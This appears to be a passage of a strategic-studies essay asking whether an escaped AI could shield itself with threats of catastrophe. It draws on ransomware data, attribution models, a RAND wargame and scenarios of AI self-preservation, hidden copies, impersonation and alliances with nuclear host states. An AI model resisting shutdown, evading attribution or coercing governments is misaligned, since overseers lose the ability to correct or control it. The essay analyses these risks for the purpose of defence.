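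To get paid, a gang has to convince the victim that it has the data and that paying will help. It can prove that it has the data by sending a few of the stolen files, but it relies on its reputation to persuade the victim that paying will help. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), which draws on cases handled by the company's incident-response arm, Coveware, notes that established groups usually leave a record of their prices, how they treat stolen data and whether their decryption tools work. Responders can use that record to forecast what a gang will do without knowing any member's name.

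An AI could prove once that it has the access or weapon it claims, then sign every later message with the same cryptographic key so that nobody else could impersonate it. Governments would know which threats came from the AI without knowing where it was. This is the best objection to the claim that an AI must choose between hiding and threatening, so it matters how well anonymous threats work.

Ransomware threats are becoming less effective. In Coveware's cases, 19 percent of victims paid in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest rate on record, down from 36 percent two years earlier. In November, Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) gave Coveware's latest figure as fewer than one in four. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that 28 percent of victims paid in 2025, down from 62.8 percent in 2024 and 78.9 percent in 2022, according to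 TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. The insurer Coalition (2026) reports that 86 percent of businesses in its 2025 claims data refused to pay.

The security company Sophos (2026) found a much higher payment rate of 48 percent among victims whose data had been encrypted, about the same as in earlier years. These figures cover different groups of victims. Coveware counts its own clients, who have professional advice, and includes cases where the gang only stole data, while Sophos counts only victims who were locked out of their files.

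The difference between locked and stolen files probably explains part of the gap. Victims who pay to unlock files get a key they can test at once, but those who pay a gang to delete stolen files get only a promise. Among Coveware's clients who had suffered only theft, just 15 percent paid. Such promises are often worthless. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) notes that police who took down the gang LockBit in February 2024 found it had kept data it had promised to delete. Advisers had told victims that LockBit had a strong financial interest in keeping its word.

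In June 2026 a group using the name Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. After a reported payment, a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of the data, so Klue's customers still faced threats. MIP Holdings, a South African technology firm, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete what it had stolen. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026), the gang then began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too.

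An AI's promise not to release a plague is like a gang's promise to delete files, since the victim can't check either one.

Group names are also becoming less useful for attribution. Help Net Security reports that 117 ransomware brands claimed a victim in the third quarter of 2026, 42 of them for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026) quotes researchers at NCC Group, a security firm, who say that a new brand is easy to create and may hide experienced criminals. When someone using the name ShinyHunters broke into a rival gang's website in September, researchers wondered whether the name was borrowed. A cryptographic key would protect an AI from such impostors, but it would only prove that two messages have the same sender, not that the sender is an AI or has a weapon.

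Ransomware gangs can also tolerate refusals better than an AI could, because they have many more victims. They listed a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026, and Chainalysis puts their takings for 2025 at about $820 million. A gang loses very little when a victim refuses, so it can survive if only one in five pays. An AI trying to protect its servers would be threatening a handful of governments, any of which might be able to destroy those servers, so a single refusal could lead to its destruction. Police also catch gang members fairly often, and an AI would face a far more determined search. In the third quarter of 2026, Spanish and German police dismantled a gang called KillSec and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16.

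AI can already carry out extortion. In July 2026, researchers identified a campaign called JadePuffer, which they believe was the first ransomware attack driven entirely by AI. Identifying AI as the attacker does not establish who wanted the money.

### Weapons with and without a return address

William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" and that a computer virus generally doesn't. Satellites and radar can trace a missile back to its launch site. A bomb smuggled in by truck would leave no such track, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, and making the material for a bomb takes large industrial plants. After an explosion, laboratories can study the debris for clues to the bomb's design and the source of its material. The attacker would have to assume that the victim would work out who did it.

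Many more actors could carry out a cyberattack than a nuclear attack, and they can copy each other's tools and work through other people's computers. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) sorts victims' mistakes into false alarms, failures to detect an attack, and misidentification of the attacker, and gives a real example of each.

In 2018 hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate a Russian attack tried to get into the Democratic National Committee's voter database, and the committee told the FBI that they seemed to be Russian. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action in Iraq, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel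 broke into the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

Attackers sometimes frame someone else. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, to cast suspicion on a country already notorious for hacking.

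Disease is even harder to trace. Infected people may travel for days before they feel ill, and doctors may take the first cases for a natural outbreak. Even when an attack is small and leaves physical evidence, finding the attacker can take years. Someone posted anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations in 2001, and the FBI did not name the man it held responsible, a government scientist, until 2008. He had died by then, so the case never went to trial.

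An untraceable weapon is useful to an AI that wants to kill people, but an AI that wants leverage would have to claim the weapon before using it and back up the claim with details that only the weapon's maker could know.

### A model of uncertain blame

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of deterrence that includes these mistakes. It has one defender and several possible attackers, one of which may randomly get an opportunity to attack and can choose whether to take it. The defender sees only a signal, which stands for all the available evidence, such as the systems hit, the location of the servers and the style of the code. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

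An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y, a number between 0 and 1, from retaliating against the guilty party, and loses 1 − y from retaliating against an innocent one. The defender therefore retaliates against a suspect only if it thinks the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75 percent sure.

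How sure it can be depends on the other suspects as well as on the evidence. Call the chance that attacker i uses an opportunity aᵢ, and the chance that its attack would produce signal s πᵢ(s). Leaving out false alarms, the probability that i is guilty is

βᵢ(s) = aᵢ πᵢ(s) / Σⱼ aⱼ πⱼ(s)

It is i's share of all the attacks that would look like this one. The full formula also adds the chance of a false alarm to the bottom of the fraction. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, its share rises and the others' shares fall. The defender then becomes less willing to retaliate against the others, so they attack more too. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that a government whose first instinct is always to blame Russia and China gives North Korea and Iran "impunity to engage in cyberattacks".

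Better detection and attribution don't always help the defender. In one of the paper's examples, the defender is Iran, the possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Iran must be at least 75 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first, Iran misses a third of the attacks by each country. The other two thirds of Israeli attacks produce a signal that points to Israel. A third of Saudi attacks produce the same signal, and another third produce one that only a Saudi attack can cause. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent. When Iran sees the signal that points to Israel, the probability that Israel attacked is 16/21, or about 76 percent, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

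Now suppose Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. The Saudi signal is no longer reliable enough for Iran to act on, so Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, which brings Iran's confidence in the Israeli signal below 75 percent as well, and it stops retaliating altogether. Both countries end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran now detects more attacks.

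In another example, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the snippet in an attack proves North Korea's guilt, but its absence makes the Americans doubt evidence they would have acted on before. North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25 to 33 percent in the paper's example. A reliable fingerprint of AI agents would likely create the same problem, since an AI that could leave the fingerprint out would look innocent.

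These examples are constructed, with numbers chosen to show that such reversals can happen. In the model, most improvements help the defender, including fewer false alarms and better detection that leaves identification no worse. The defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, though the best policy may be to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

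### Adding AI agents to the suspects

Suppose that a hostile state has carried out eight of every ten attacks of a certain kind on a power grid, and criminals the other two (the numbers are invented). The victim retaliates if it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked, so at 80 percent it retaliates against the state. Now uncontrolled AI agents begin to carry out such attacks as often as the criminals do. The state's share falls to 8 out of 12, or 67 percent, and the victim no longer retaliates. The state can now plausibly deny its attacks, even though it has had no dealings with the AI agents. It can increase its attacks by half before its share returns to 75 percent (12 out of 16).

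The effect is largest if the AI doesn't care about punishment. In the model, an attacker attacks at every opportunity if it gains more from attacking than it would lose from retaliation. Each of its attacks makes everyone else less suspect. An AI that doesn't mind losing copies of itself, as Shulman fears, might be such an attacker.

States could also imitate an AI. In a model by Baliga and colleagues, an attacker that can pose as another prefers to pose as those that are more aggressive and easier to detect, identify and imitate. Rogue AI agents may come to meet all of these conditions, and a state could imitate them by running the same publicly available AI models with similar instructions. Each real incident would therefore make the next false one more believable. An AI could also make its attacks look like China's. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against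 Cyberattacks* describes Titan Rain, a series of attacks on American computers in which experts suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out rogue Chinese civilians or another country covering its tracks.

If AI agents carry out an attack, a government can admit that they came from its laboratory but deny that it ordered the attack. The model doesn't include this kind of denial. Investigators might trace the attack perfectly and still not know whether anyone intended it. Other states could announce in advance that they will hold a government responsible for any AI that runs on its territory. That would make the denial less useful, but it would also give a government that had really lost control of an AI a strong reason to keep quiet. Early warning might be what everyone else most needed in that case.

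Deniability is useful to an attacker who profits from the act itself. A spy who steals an aircraft design has the design whether or not anyone knows who took it. A shield works by making others afraid to act against its owner, so an AI that hid among the many possible suspects would lose the protection it wanted from its weapon.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that simulated a crisis of this kind. Vermeer, who led the study of extinction, is a co-author. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. About 50 people took part in total, including current and former officials, RAND analysts and other researchers. They played the senior members of the US National Security Council, and each session lasted two hours and had two turns.

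In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate.

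The players couldn't choose a response until they knew who had attacked. If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt possible Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can't mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Players also said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, which is dangerous when the most obvious suspect is the wrong one.

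The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run, the players tried to shut down systems that might be infected, though they doubted that the government could do it well.

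Anonymity gave the agents time and turned their opponents against each other, but it didn't make anybody reluctant to attack them. When the players considered shutting systems down, they worried about practical difficulties, economic side effects and public panic, but they had no threat from the agents to weigh. If the agents had announced that a shutdown would set off something worse, the players would have had to consider leaving them alone. But the players would also have known from the first day that they were dealing with an AI and needed China's help.

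The exercise can't show what a real government would do. The participants were volunteers in a short role-play, the organisers adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and the script supplied the correct answer after a week. A real government might wait much longer, or get a confident answer that was wrong. Some of the capabilities the participants asked for would address this, such as being able to find out quickly who had made or owned an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental.

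### How long attribution took in 2026

A real intrusion in 2026 gives some idea of the delays. Between 11 and 13 July, intruders broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began and seven days after it ended. That is close to the week that RAND had written into its script.

This was probably an easy case. The company that traced the agents was also running them, so it could compare the intrusion with its own activity. After tracing them, it could act on the agents directly, and pauses in training followed. An outside investigator would have had to ask the company for that information. In Shulman's scenario, even the company couldn't trust its own records.

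The second case surfaced much more slowly. An intrusion into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June, but the Australian government didn't receive a report of it until September. The report's date doesn't show when anyone first noticed the intrusion, so part of the delay may have been spent investigating it and deciding to tell the government. Whatever the reason for the delay, the government, as the victim, couldn't respond until it heard about the intrusion.

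The UK's AI Security Institute also ran a test in which an agent used false identities. Such an agent could cause the kind of misidentification that Baliga and colleagues describe. But a controlled test can't show how long a false identity would stand up to a police investigation.

None of these incidents involved a threat of catastrophe. They are evidence about how long an AI agent's actions can go unnoticed or unexplained, but very weak evidence about whether governments would give in to an AI that made demands. The delays range from about a week to about three months, which is plenty of time to copy files or steal money but very little time to build the factories in Shulman's scenario.

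### Small thefts and open threats

A hidden AI with modest aims doesn't need a shield. If it takes small amounts of computing time and money under other people's names, the victims don't know that they have lost anything to an AI, so they never consider whether to retaliate. Iran likewise didn't respond to Stuxnet for over a year because it didn't know it was under attack.

But the risk adds up. If each theft carries a 5 percent chance of exposing the AI, the chance that somebody has found it after 20 thefts is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Large gains are also harder to hide than small ones. A factory needs a site, a power connection and an owner on paper, and a new data centre needs all of these on a much larger scale.

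An AI could try to get both advantages by hiding while it prepared a weapon and revealing itself only when someone found it or when it was ready. This is roughly what Shulman has in mind when he treats the threat as a fallback, and it is a better plan than staying hidden or being open throughout. Some states have built nuclear weapons in secret and announced them afterwards.

However, an AI that starts making threats only once it is discovered may have just hours to make them credible. India, by contrast, had about a year to get used to a nuclear-armed Pakistan before the fighting at Kargil. The AI would have to show that the weapon exists, that it controls the weapon and that it isn't a hoaxer or a foreign intelligence service, while people were already disconnecting servers. The better it had hidden, the less people would know about it, and it would lack the track record of an established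 ransomware gang.

An AI could stay vague about some things, such as how many weapons it has or how many copies of itself are running. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, model a defender who sends noisy signals about its ability to retaliate, and in some of the model's outcomes this deters an attacker. The attacker in that model, however, knows whom it is up against. Governments can fear an opponent without knowing how strong it is, but they have much less reason to stop if they are unsure it exists.

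Deniability helps an AI most while it is making small covert gains. It undermines an open shield, because the AI has to give up much of its cover when it asks governments to leave something alone.

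## Having no territory to hold or lose

Land plays three roles when a state attacks from behind a nuclear shield. It is the prize, like the heights above Kargil. It marks where the aggression stops, because the victim can see whether an invader has halted at a ridge or a river. It also exposes the aggressor to retaliation, since a state that seizes a province still has cities, factories and an army that the victim can hit. An AI has no territory, so it would need substitutes for land, and these fill some of the roles much better than others.

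### What an AI would hold

An AI that escaped its developers' control could hold copies of itself, money, influence over people, and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems run on).

An AI hardly needs a shield to protect the copies it has made of itself or the influence it has gained over people. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are a file. If an AI has hidden that file on computers in twenty countries, a government can't recover the copies by escalating, because it doesn't know where they are. An army also can't undo an official's trust in the AI's advice the way it could retake a ridge.

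Shulman told Patel that North Korea already steals cryptocurrency to raise revenue, and that an AI could use such funds to hire people. But he added that nobody builds "a nation-scale military" by stealing tens of billions of dollars.

The AI would most need to protect its compute. A copy on a hard disk does nothing until chips run it, and a large model needs a lot of chips. In Shulman's example, a model has 80 terabytes of weights and each chip has 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so a single working copy would need 500 to 1,000 chips. The AI could distil many, but not all, of its skills into a smaller model. For anything ambitious, it would want big data centres, which other people own.

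Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that draws on satellite images and building permits, covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, at just 86 sites. It has since grown to 96 sites, whose computing hardware can draw 15.1 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The five largest sites account for about a quarter of the hardware's power capacity.

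The table shows the four largest AI data centers by estimated power capacity, with each site's owner and users. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and Epoch AI's wider data.

| Site | Owner | Users | Power for computing (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 |
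| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 |

These are rough figures. About four in five of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier AI don't own the chips they use. An AI that took over the servers it ran on would often seize property that its developer rents.

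An AI would have a weaker hold on a data centre than Pakistan's soldiers had on the peaks at Kargil. The soldiers had their own weapons and supply lines. An AI that controlled the software at New Carlisle would be running in buildings that Amazon owns and staffs, under the laws of Indiana and the United States. India had to send men uphill under fire to retake the peaks, whereas a data centre's owner is already inside it, although switching one off may be harder than it sounds.

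Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. This concentration helps the AI in one way, because deterring the US government alone would protect most of the world's AI compute.

Some compute is also harder to find than the large sites. More than half of the world's total lay outside the 86 sites that Epoch AI had mapped, and data centres below 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. But somebody in China runs those chips and pays for their electricity, so they are hidden mainly from the American officials who control exports.

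### Where the taking stops

During the Kargil fighting, India's forces could stop at the Line of Control without negotiating a limit because both armies already knew where the line was. Schelling called such an obvious solution a focal point. For example, two people who have to pick the same positive number without talking tend to pick 1. Armies stop at rivers, coasts and borders for similar reasons.

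The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that humans and AIs may lack focal points like these, so a conflict between them could slide into total war. He uses a simple game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3.

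Suppose one side thinks the other will hold back with probability r. Holding back is then worth 0.4r and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2r, so holding back is better only if r is more than one half. Both sides would prefer a limited war, but each needs to think the other is more likely than not to hold back too. A border that both recognise can give them that confidence.

Goldstein, following Schelling, says that a limit works best when it applies to both sides and each can answer a breach in kind. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed aiming at Soviet forces instead of Soviet cities, to give Moscow a strong reason to spare American cities. An AI has no cities that humans could offer to spare in return, and it may have no civilians either, since any copy might join the fight. The usual distinctions between weapons also matter less to an AI, because a plague can't infect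 software and a nuclear bomb may be no worse for it than any other bomb that wrecks a server.

Distance also helps less. States find it hard to project force across an ocean, which lets distant rivals leave each other alone, but software can reach any connected computer. Goldstein adds that data centres may stand inside human cities, so that people could not attack the AI without killing their neighbours. This is truer of Colossus 2, which is in Memphis, than of the site in New Carlisle, a small town.

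Goldstein is writing about how to keep a war small. A shield also needs visible limits to keep down L, the loss that the victim expects. At Kargil, India could send patrols to find out where the incursion ended. If an AI promises to keep to three data centres, it can copy itself to a fourth without crossing a line that a patrol could watch. Governments would therefore have to include what it might take next in L.

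The AI might still be able to offer some limits that people could check. For example, it could promise to keep its power use at a particular site below a certain number of megawatts. Epoch AI can estimate a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment, and an electricity supplier can measure what the site actually uses. This would cap how much computing the AI did there, but not what the computing was for, since designing weapons and playing chess can use the same amount of power.

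### Giving AIs a country

Goldstein suggests that people could create focal points if they are missing. He borrows one idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" that would state in advance the penalty for each hostile act. For AI, a list might pair each human city with a compute cluster that people would destroy if the AI destroyed the city.

His bolder proposal is to grant AIs a physical state, such as Antarctica. Disputes between humans and AIs could then centre on that state's borders, which might keep a war from spreading. Having a state would also give the AIs something to lose. The proposal would thus restore all three functions of territory.

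The best objection comes from Goldstein's own paper. He explains that some bargains are unstable because the thing being divided makes its owner stronger, as with the Golan Heights, which Israel seized in 1967. Whoever held the high ground would have a decisive advantage, so no division of it could last. A territory where AIs could build data centres and factories would be a far more extreme case, because each year of peace would make them better able to break it. If people kept the territory too poor for that, the AIs would have little reason to want it.

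Borders are also better at keeping out armies than software. An AI with its machines in Antarctica could still run copies of itself in Frankfurt. And if governments handed over a country because an AI had threatened them, the next AI would learn that threats work. The proposal makes more sense as an arrangement with AIs that have made no threats and are not yet strong, though few governments would see any need to give up land at that stage.

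Price lists would be cheaper and wouldn't make the AI stronger, but the clusters on the list belong to people. Destroying New Carlisle to punish an AI would destroy Amazon's property and interrupt services its customers rely on, so the AI might doubt that anyone would do it. A price list would also deter the AI only if it minded losing the cluster.

### What retaliation could threaten

Shulman doubts that an AI would much mind the destruction of its copies. Developers create and delete copies of an AI all the time during training, and he thinks the goals this process produces probably won't include much concern for the survival of any one copy. If so, an AI could accept mutual destruction as long as some copies survived somewhere with the means to rebuild. He imagines remote facilities with enough equipment to make tools, use those to make other tools, and eventually build up a whole industry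 again.

Patel compared the other copies to worker ants, which die readily to save their queen. Shulman accepted the point but stressed the main limit: with today's technology, the seed would have to be very large. A modern chip depends on an enormous supply chain, and he called a compact substitute for it "a very extreme technological demand".

States also accept the loss of individuals. Soviet leaders had sent millions of soldiers to their deaths in the Second World War, and nuclear weapons still deterred them, because a nuclear war would have destroyed the state itself. An AI's copies are more like a state's soldiers than its cities. The AI's ability to keep pursuing its goals would correspond to the state itself, and people can threaten that ability until the AI has Shulman's seed.

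*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* was written by people who work with Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It expresses doubt about deterring a rogue AI because deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. But a highly capable AI should be very good at perceiving threats and weighing costs. The paper also describes the AI as "self-preserving", and an AI that wants to preserve itself has something to lose.

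The stronger argument is that once an AI can replicate and secure its own computing and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may stop working on it. That is plausible, but it describes an AI that is already independent, and the AI wants a shield in order to become independent. The paper's recommendation to prepare dedicated teams and place resources in advance makes sense whether or not deterrence works.

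Before that point an AI could lose three things that matter to it even if copies don't.

One is hardware. Without large data centres it would have fewer working copies, or weaker ones.

An AI could also lose time. Even at today's rapid pace, a very large data centre takes up to two years to build, and people would be very unlikely to build the AI a replacement after a strike. A two-year delay would be especially harmful to an AI that makes threats only because it can't wait, as in Shulman's scenario.

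The last is the achievement of its goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) sets out the standard argument that an AI cannot achieve most goals after it is shut down, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The AI need not care about survival for its own sake, but the paper also describes how it might come to. If people train it to shut itself down and reward each step towards that, it may learn to stay on and keep collecting the rewards. Threats of shutdown should have some effect on either kind of AI.

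Whether they have enough effect depends on what the AI expects to happen if it gives in. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that can either confront humans, at some loss to itself, or leave them in charge and risk being shut down. It concludes that a misaligned AI will almost always favour removing the shutdown risk at some point. The loss at which confrontation stops being worthwhile depends on how likely shutdown is and how much the AI values the future.

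In a simplified example with invented numbers, an AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that people will shut it down if it stands down, and a 70 percent chance that a strike will destroy it if it makes threats. It makes the threats, because they raise its chance of surviving from 10 percent to 30 percent. Raising the strike's chance of success to 85 percent wouldn't change its choice, because 15 percent is still better than 10. But it would stand down if the risk of being shut down afterward fell to 50 percent.

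So people would have to pair the threat with some assurance, and it is hard to see what they could honestly promise. The United States could deter the Soviet Union without planning to abolish it once it backed down, but developers who discover a misaligned AI want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI knows this. They might offer to store its weights, or to pursue some harmless part of its goals. A cautious AI might accept, but it would have no way to enforce the deal.

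All of this assumes that the AI objects to being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usual formal and informal presentations of that claim need substantial further assumptions and evidence. Some misaligned AIs may be indifferent to shutdown. Threatening to shut them down would be pointless, but they would also have no reason to shield themselves from it. An AI that demands that governments spare its servers has shown that it wants to keep them, which weakens the case that it cannot be deterred.

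### A terrorist group with a bomb

A terrorist group with a nuclear weapon would also make threats without having a country. There is little evidence about how this would work, because no group has ever had one, as far as anyone knows. In 1974 someone threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless he received 200,000 dollars. The threat was a hoax, but it led the United States to set up a specialist team to search for nuclear devices. In November 1995 the Chechen separatist commander Shamil Basayev told Russian television journalists where to find a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park. The caesium couldn't have caused a nuclear explosion, but it proved that his side could get radioactive material into Moscow. The war continued until the following August, when Russia agreed to withdraw after the separatists had retaken the Chechen capital, Grozny, with conventional weapons.

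In his 2005 Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling argued that terrorists who got a bomb would probably conclude, after weeks of discussion, that they could gain more from the influence it gave them than from detonating it. If they could prove that they had it, they would gain some of the standing of a nation. This supports Shulman's view that an actor without territory can bargain like a nuclear power.

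A group without territory has almost nothing to shield. If it wants troops to leave a country or a government to release prisoners, it must rely on compellence, at which even nuclear states do badly. It could use the bomb to protect a training camp, but it would have to identify the camp. A group with one bomb also loses its leverage if it uses it, and the longer it waits, the more time the police have to search.

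Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva, in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), argue against the common view that threats can't work on people who have no country and are willing to die, because governments can threaten a group's political goals. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which wanted self-rule in the southern Philippines and had reason to distance itself from al-Qaeda and its allies because ties to them put self-rule at risk. The approach works best on groups whose goals leave room for a deal, and the same should be true of AIs. An AI that wanted a modest amount of compute for some odd project of its own would have something to gain by keeping on good terms with people, while one whose goals required control of everything would not.

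Territory can also make a group more vulnerable. Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014 and began to tax and govern like a state. Holding the city brought it money and recruits but also gave its enemies fixed places to attack, and it lost the city in 2017. A group that has lost its land can scatter and live on in ordinary houses. A large AI would find it much harder to scatter if each working copy needs hundreds of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. It would then depend more on particular buildings than a terrorist group does, even though it has no country.

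### An AI under a nuclear state's protection

An AI could solve most of these problems by finding a state to take it in. Its servers would then be on sovereign territory, within recognised borders, and governments would know where to send their threats. If the host had nuclear weapons, anyone who attacked the servers would risk war with a nuclear power, so the AI would have a real nuclear shield, though one that belonged to the host.

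Shulman thinks an AI might seek such a bargain. It could copy its weights abroad and approach the leaders of a country that had fallen behind, such as North Korea, Russia or China. The host would provide workers and physical infrastructure, including server farms under the AI's control. In return, the AI would supply technology that let the host catch up. The host could check some of the benefits at once. The AI could also point out that if this government refused, another might accept.

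Patel found it hard to believe that any government would be "stupid enough" to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, for example that it had no quarrel with humanity and that treating its host well would take very little of its resources. A government that expects to lose to its rivals anyway may find such arguments tempting.

Patel also suggested that the AI could pretend to be a criminal gang that needed a server farm. That might get the AI some compute but not a nuclear shield, because no state would risk nuclear war to protect what it believed was a criminal gang.

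Even a willing host might not protect the AI from everything. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States demanded that the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden. They refused, and an American-led invasion soon drove them from power. In May 2011, after finding bin Laden in Pakistan, the United States sent a small force by helicopter, which killed him and left the same night. It is unclear whether anyone in Pakistan's government had been sheltering him, and the United States had other reasons not to fight a country whose help it needed. Still, the contrast fits the tolerance rule, since Pakistan's nuclear arsenal made an invasion very dangerous but did not stop a raid.

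The same could happen to an AI's host. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, that secretly sabotaging the data centre carries a 0.5 percent risk of starting one, and that bombing it carries a 5 percent risk. The rival's expected loss from nuclear war is then 5 if it sabotages the data centre and 50 if it bombs it. If it expected to lose 20 by leaving the AI alone, it would sabotage the data centre but not bomb it.

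*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that nobody knows which attacks on AI infrastructure would cross states' red lines, and that much will depend on how far a state's armed forces rely on the AI. This would give an AI good reason to make itself essential to its host's military as fast as it could, and rivals good reason to act before it did.

The host should worry about the AI too. Shulman draws a comparison with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local peoples did most of the fighting against the Aztecs and later came under Spanish rule themselves. The host faces a commitment problem because the AI needs it at the start but may not need it later, and nothing the AI promises now would bind it then. The host would also be the first country within the AI's reach.

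The AI also has reasons to distrust a government. Once the government has the weights and the buildings, it can make its own copy of the AI, try to retrain it, and abandon the bargain.

Governments have also been careful about sharing this kind of power. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), argue that a state that handed over a bomb would have to expect others to trace it back and retaliate for an attack the state didn't control. A state that openly sheltered an AI would be even less likely to escape blame, since everyone would know where the AI was.

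The states with the strongest motive to accept also have the least to offer. Outside the United States and China, all countries combined have less than a fifth of the AI compute installed since 2022. China has more, but it also has its own AI companies, and its data centre at Horinger, which runs on Huawei chips, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. North Korea could offer a nuclear arsenal, a closed border and plenty of labour, but the AI would have to bring in most of the chips.

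A state without nuclear weapons would offer an AI even less. Goldstein worries that AIs might win a civil war in a weak state and take it over, and suggests that other countries could commit in advance to intervene. That commitment would be easy to believe if the weak state had only an ordinary army. If the AI also had a weapon that could kill millions, it could threaten to use it to defend the country, and the countries that had promised to intervene would have to decide whether to keep their promise.

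## Whether an AI's threat would be believed

A threat protects the one who makes it only if other people take it seriously. Credibility is how strongly the target of a threat believes that the threatener can and would carry it out. It largely determines p in the tolerance rule, L < p × D. It depends on whether the threatener can do the harm, whether it would do so if people resisted, whether it would hold back if they obeyed, and whether the speaker controls the weapon.

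A nuclear state's threat is believable in most respects. Everyone knows that Russia could destroy a city, one government speaks for the whole arsenal, and a state that gets what it wants has little reason to start a nuclear war anyway. The main doubt is whether it would use its weapons when doing so could destroy it too. An AI's threat would raise serious doubts on all four points.

AI agents may have to judge threats themselves. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives one such agent instructions to ignore bluffs, threats nobody could carry out, and threats of harm too small to matter. A government facing a threat of mass death would know that the harm was large enough to matter, but it could not rule out that the threat was a bluff or impossible to carry out.

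### Proving that the weapon works

A nuclear test is a very good way to show that a threat is real. When India and Pakistan tested their bombs in 1998, distant earthquake sensors detected the explosions. A test uses up one bomb but leaves the rest of the arsenal as dangerous as before, because knowing that a bomb works doesn't help the other side stop the next one.

A cyber weapon is much harder to demonstrate than a nuclear weapon because it usually depends on a flaw that the defender hasn't noticed. If an AI proves it can shut down a power grid by turning off part of it for an hour, engineers learn where to look, and that threat ends once they repair the flaw. If the AI only claims to have found a flaw, its threat is hard to tell from a hoax.

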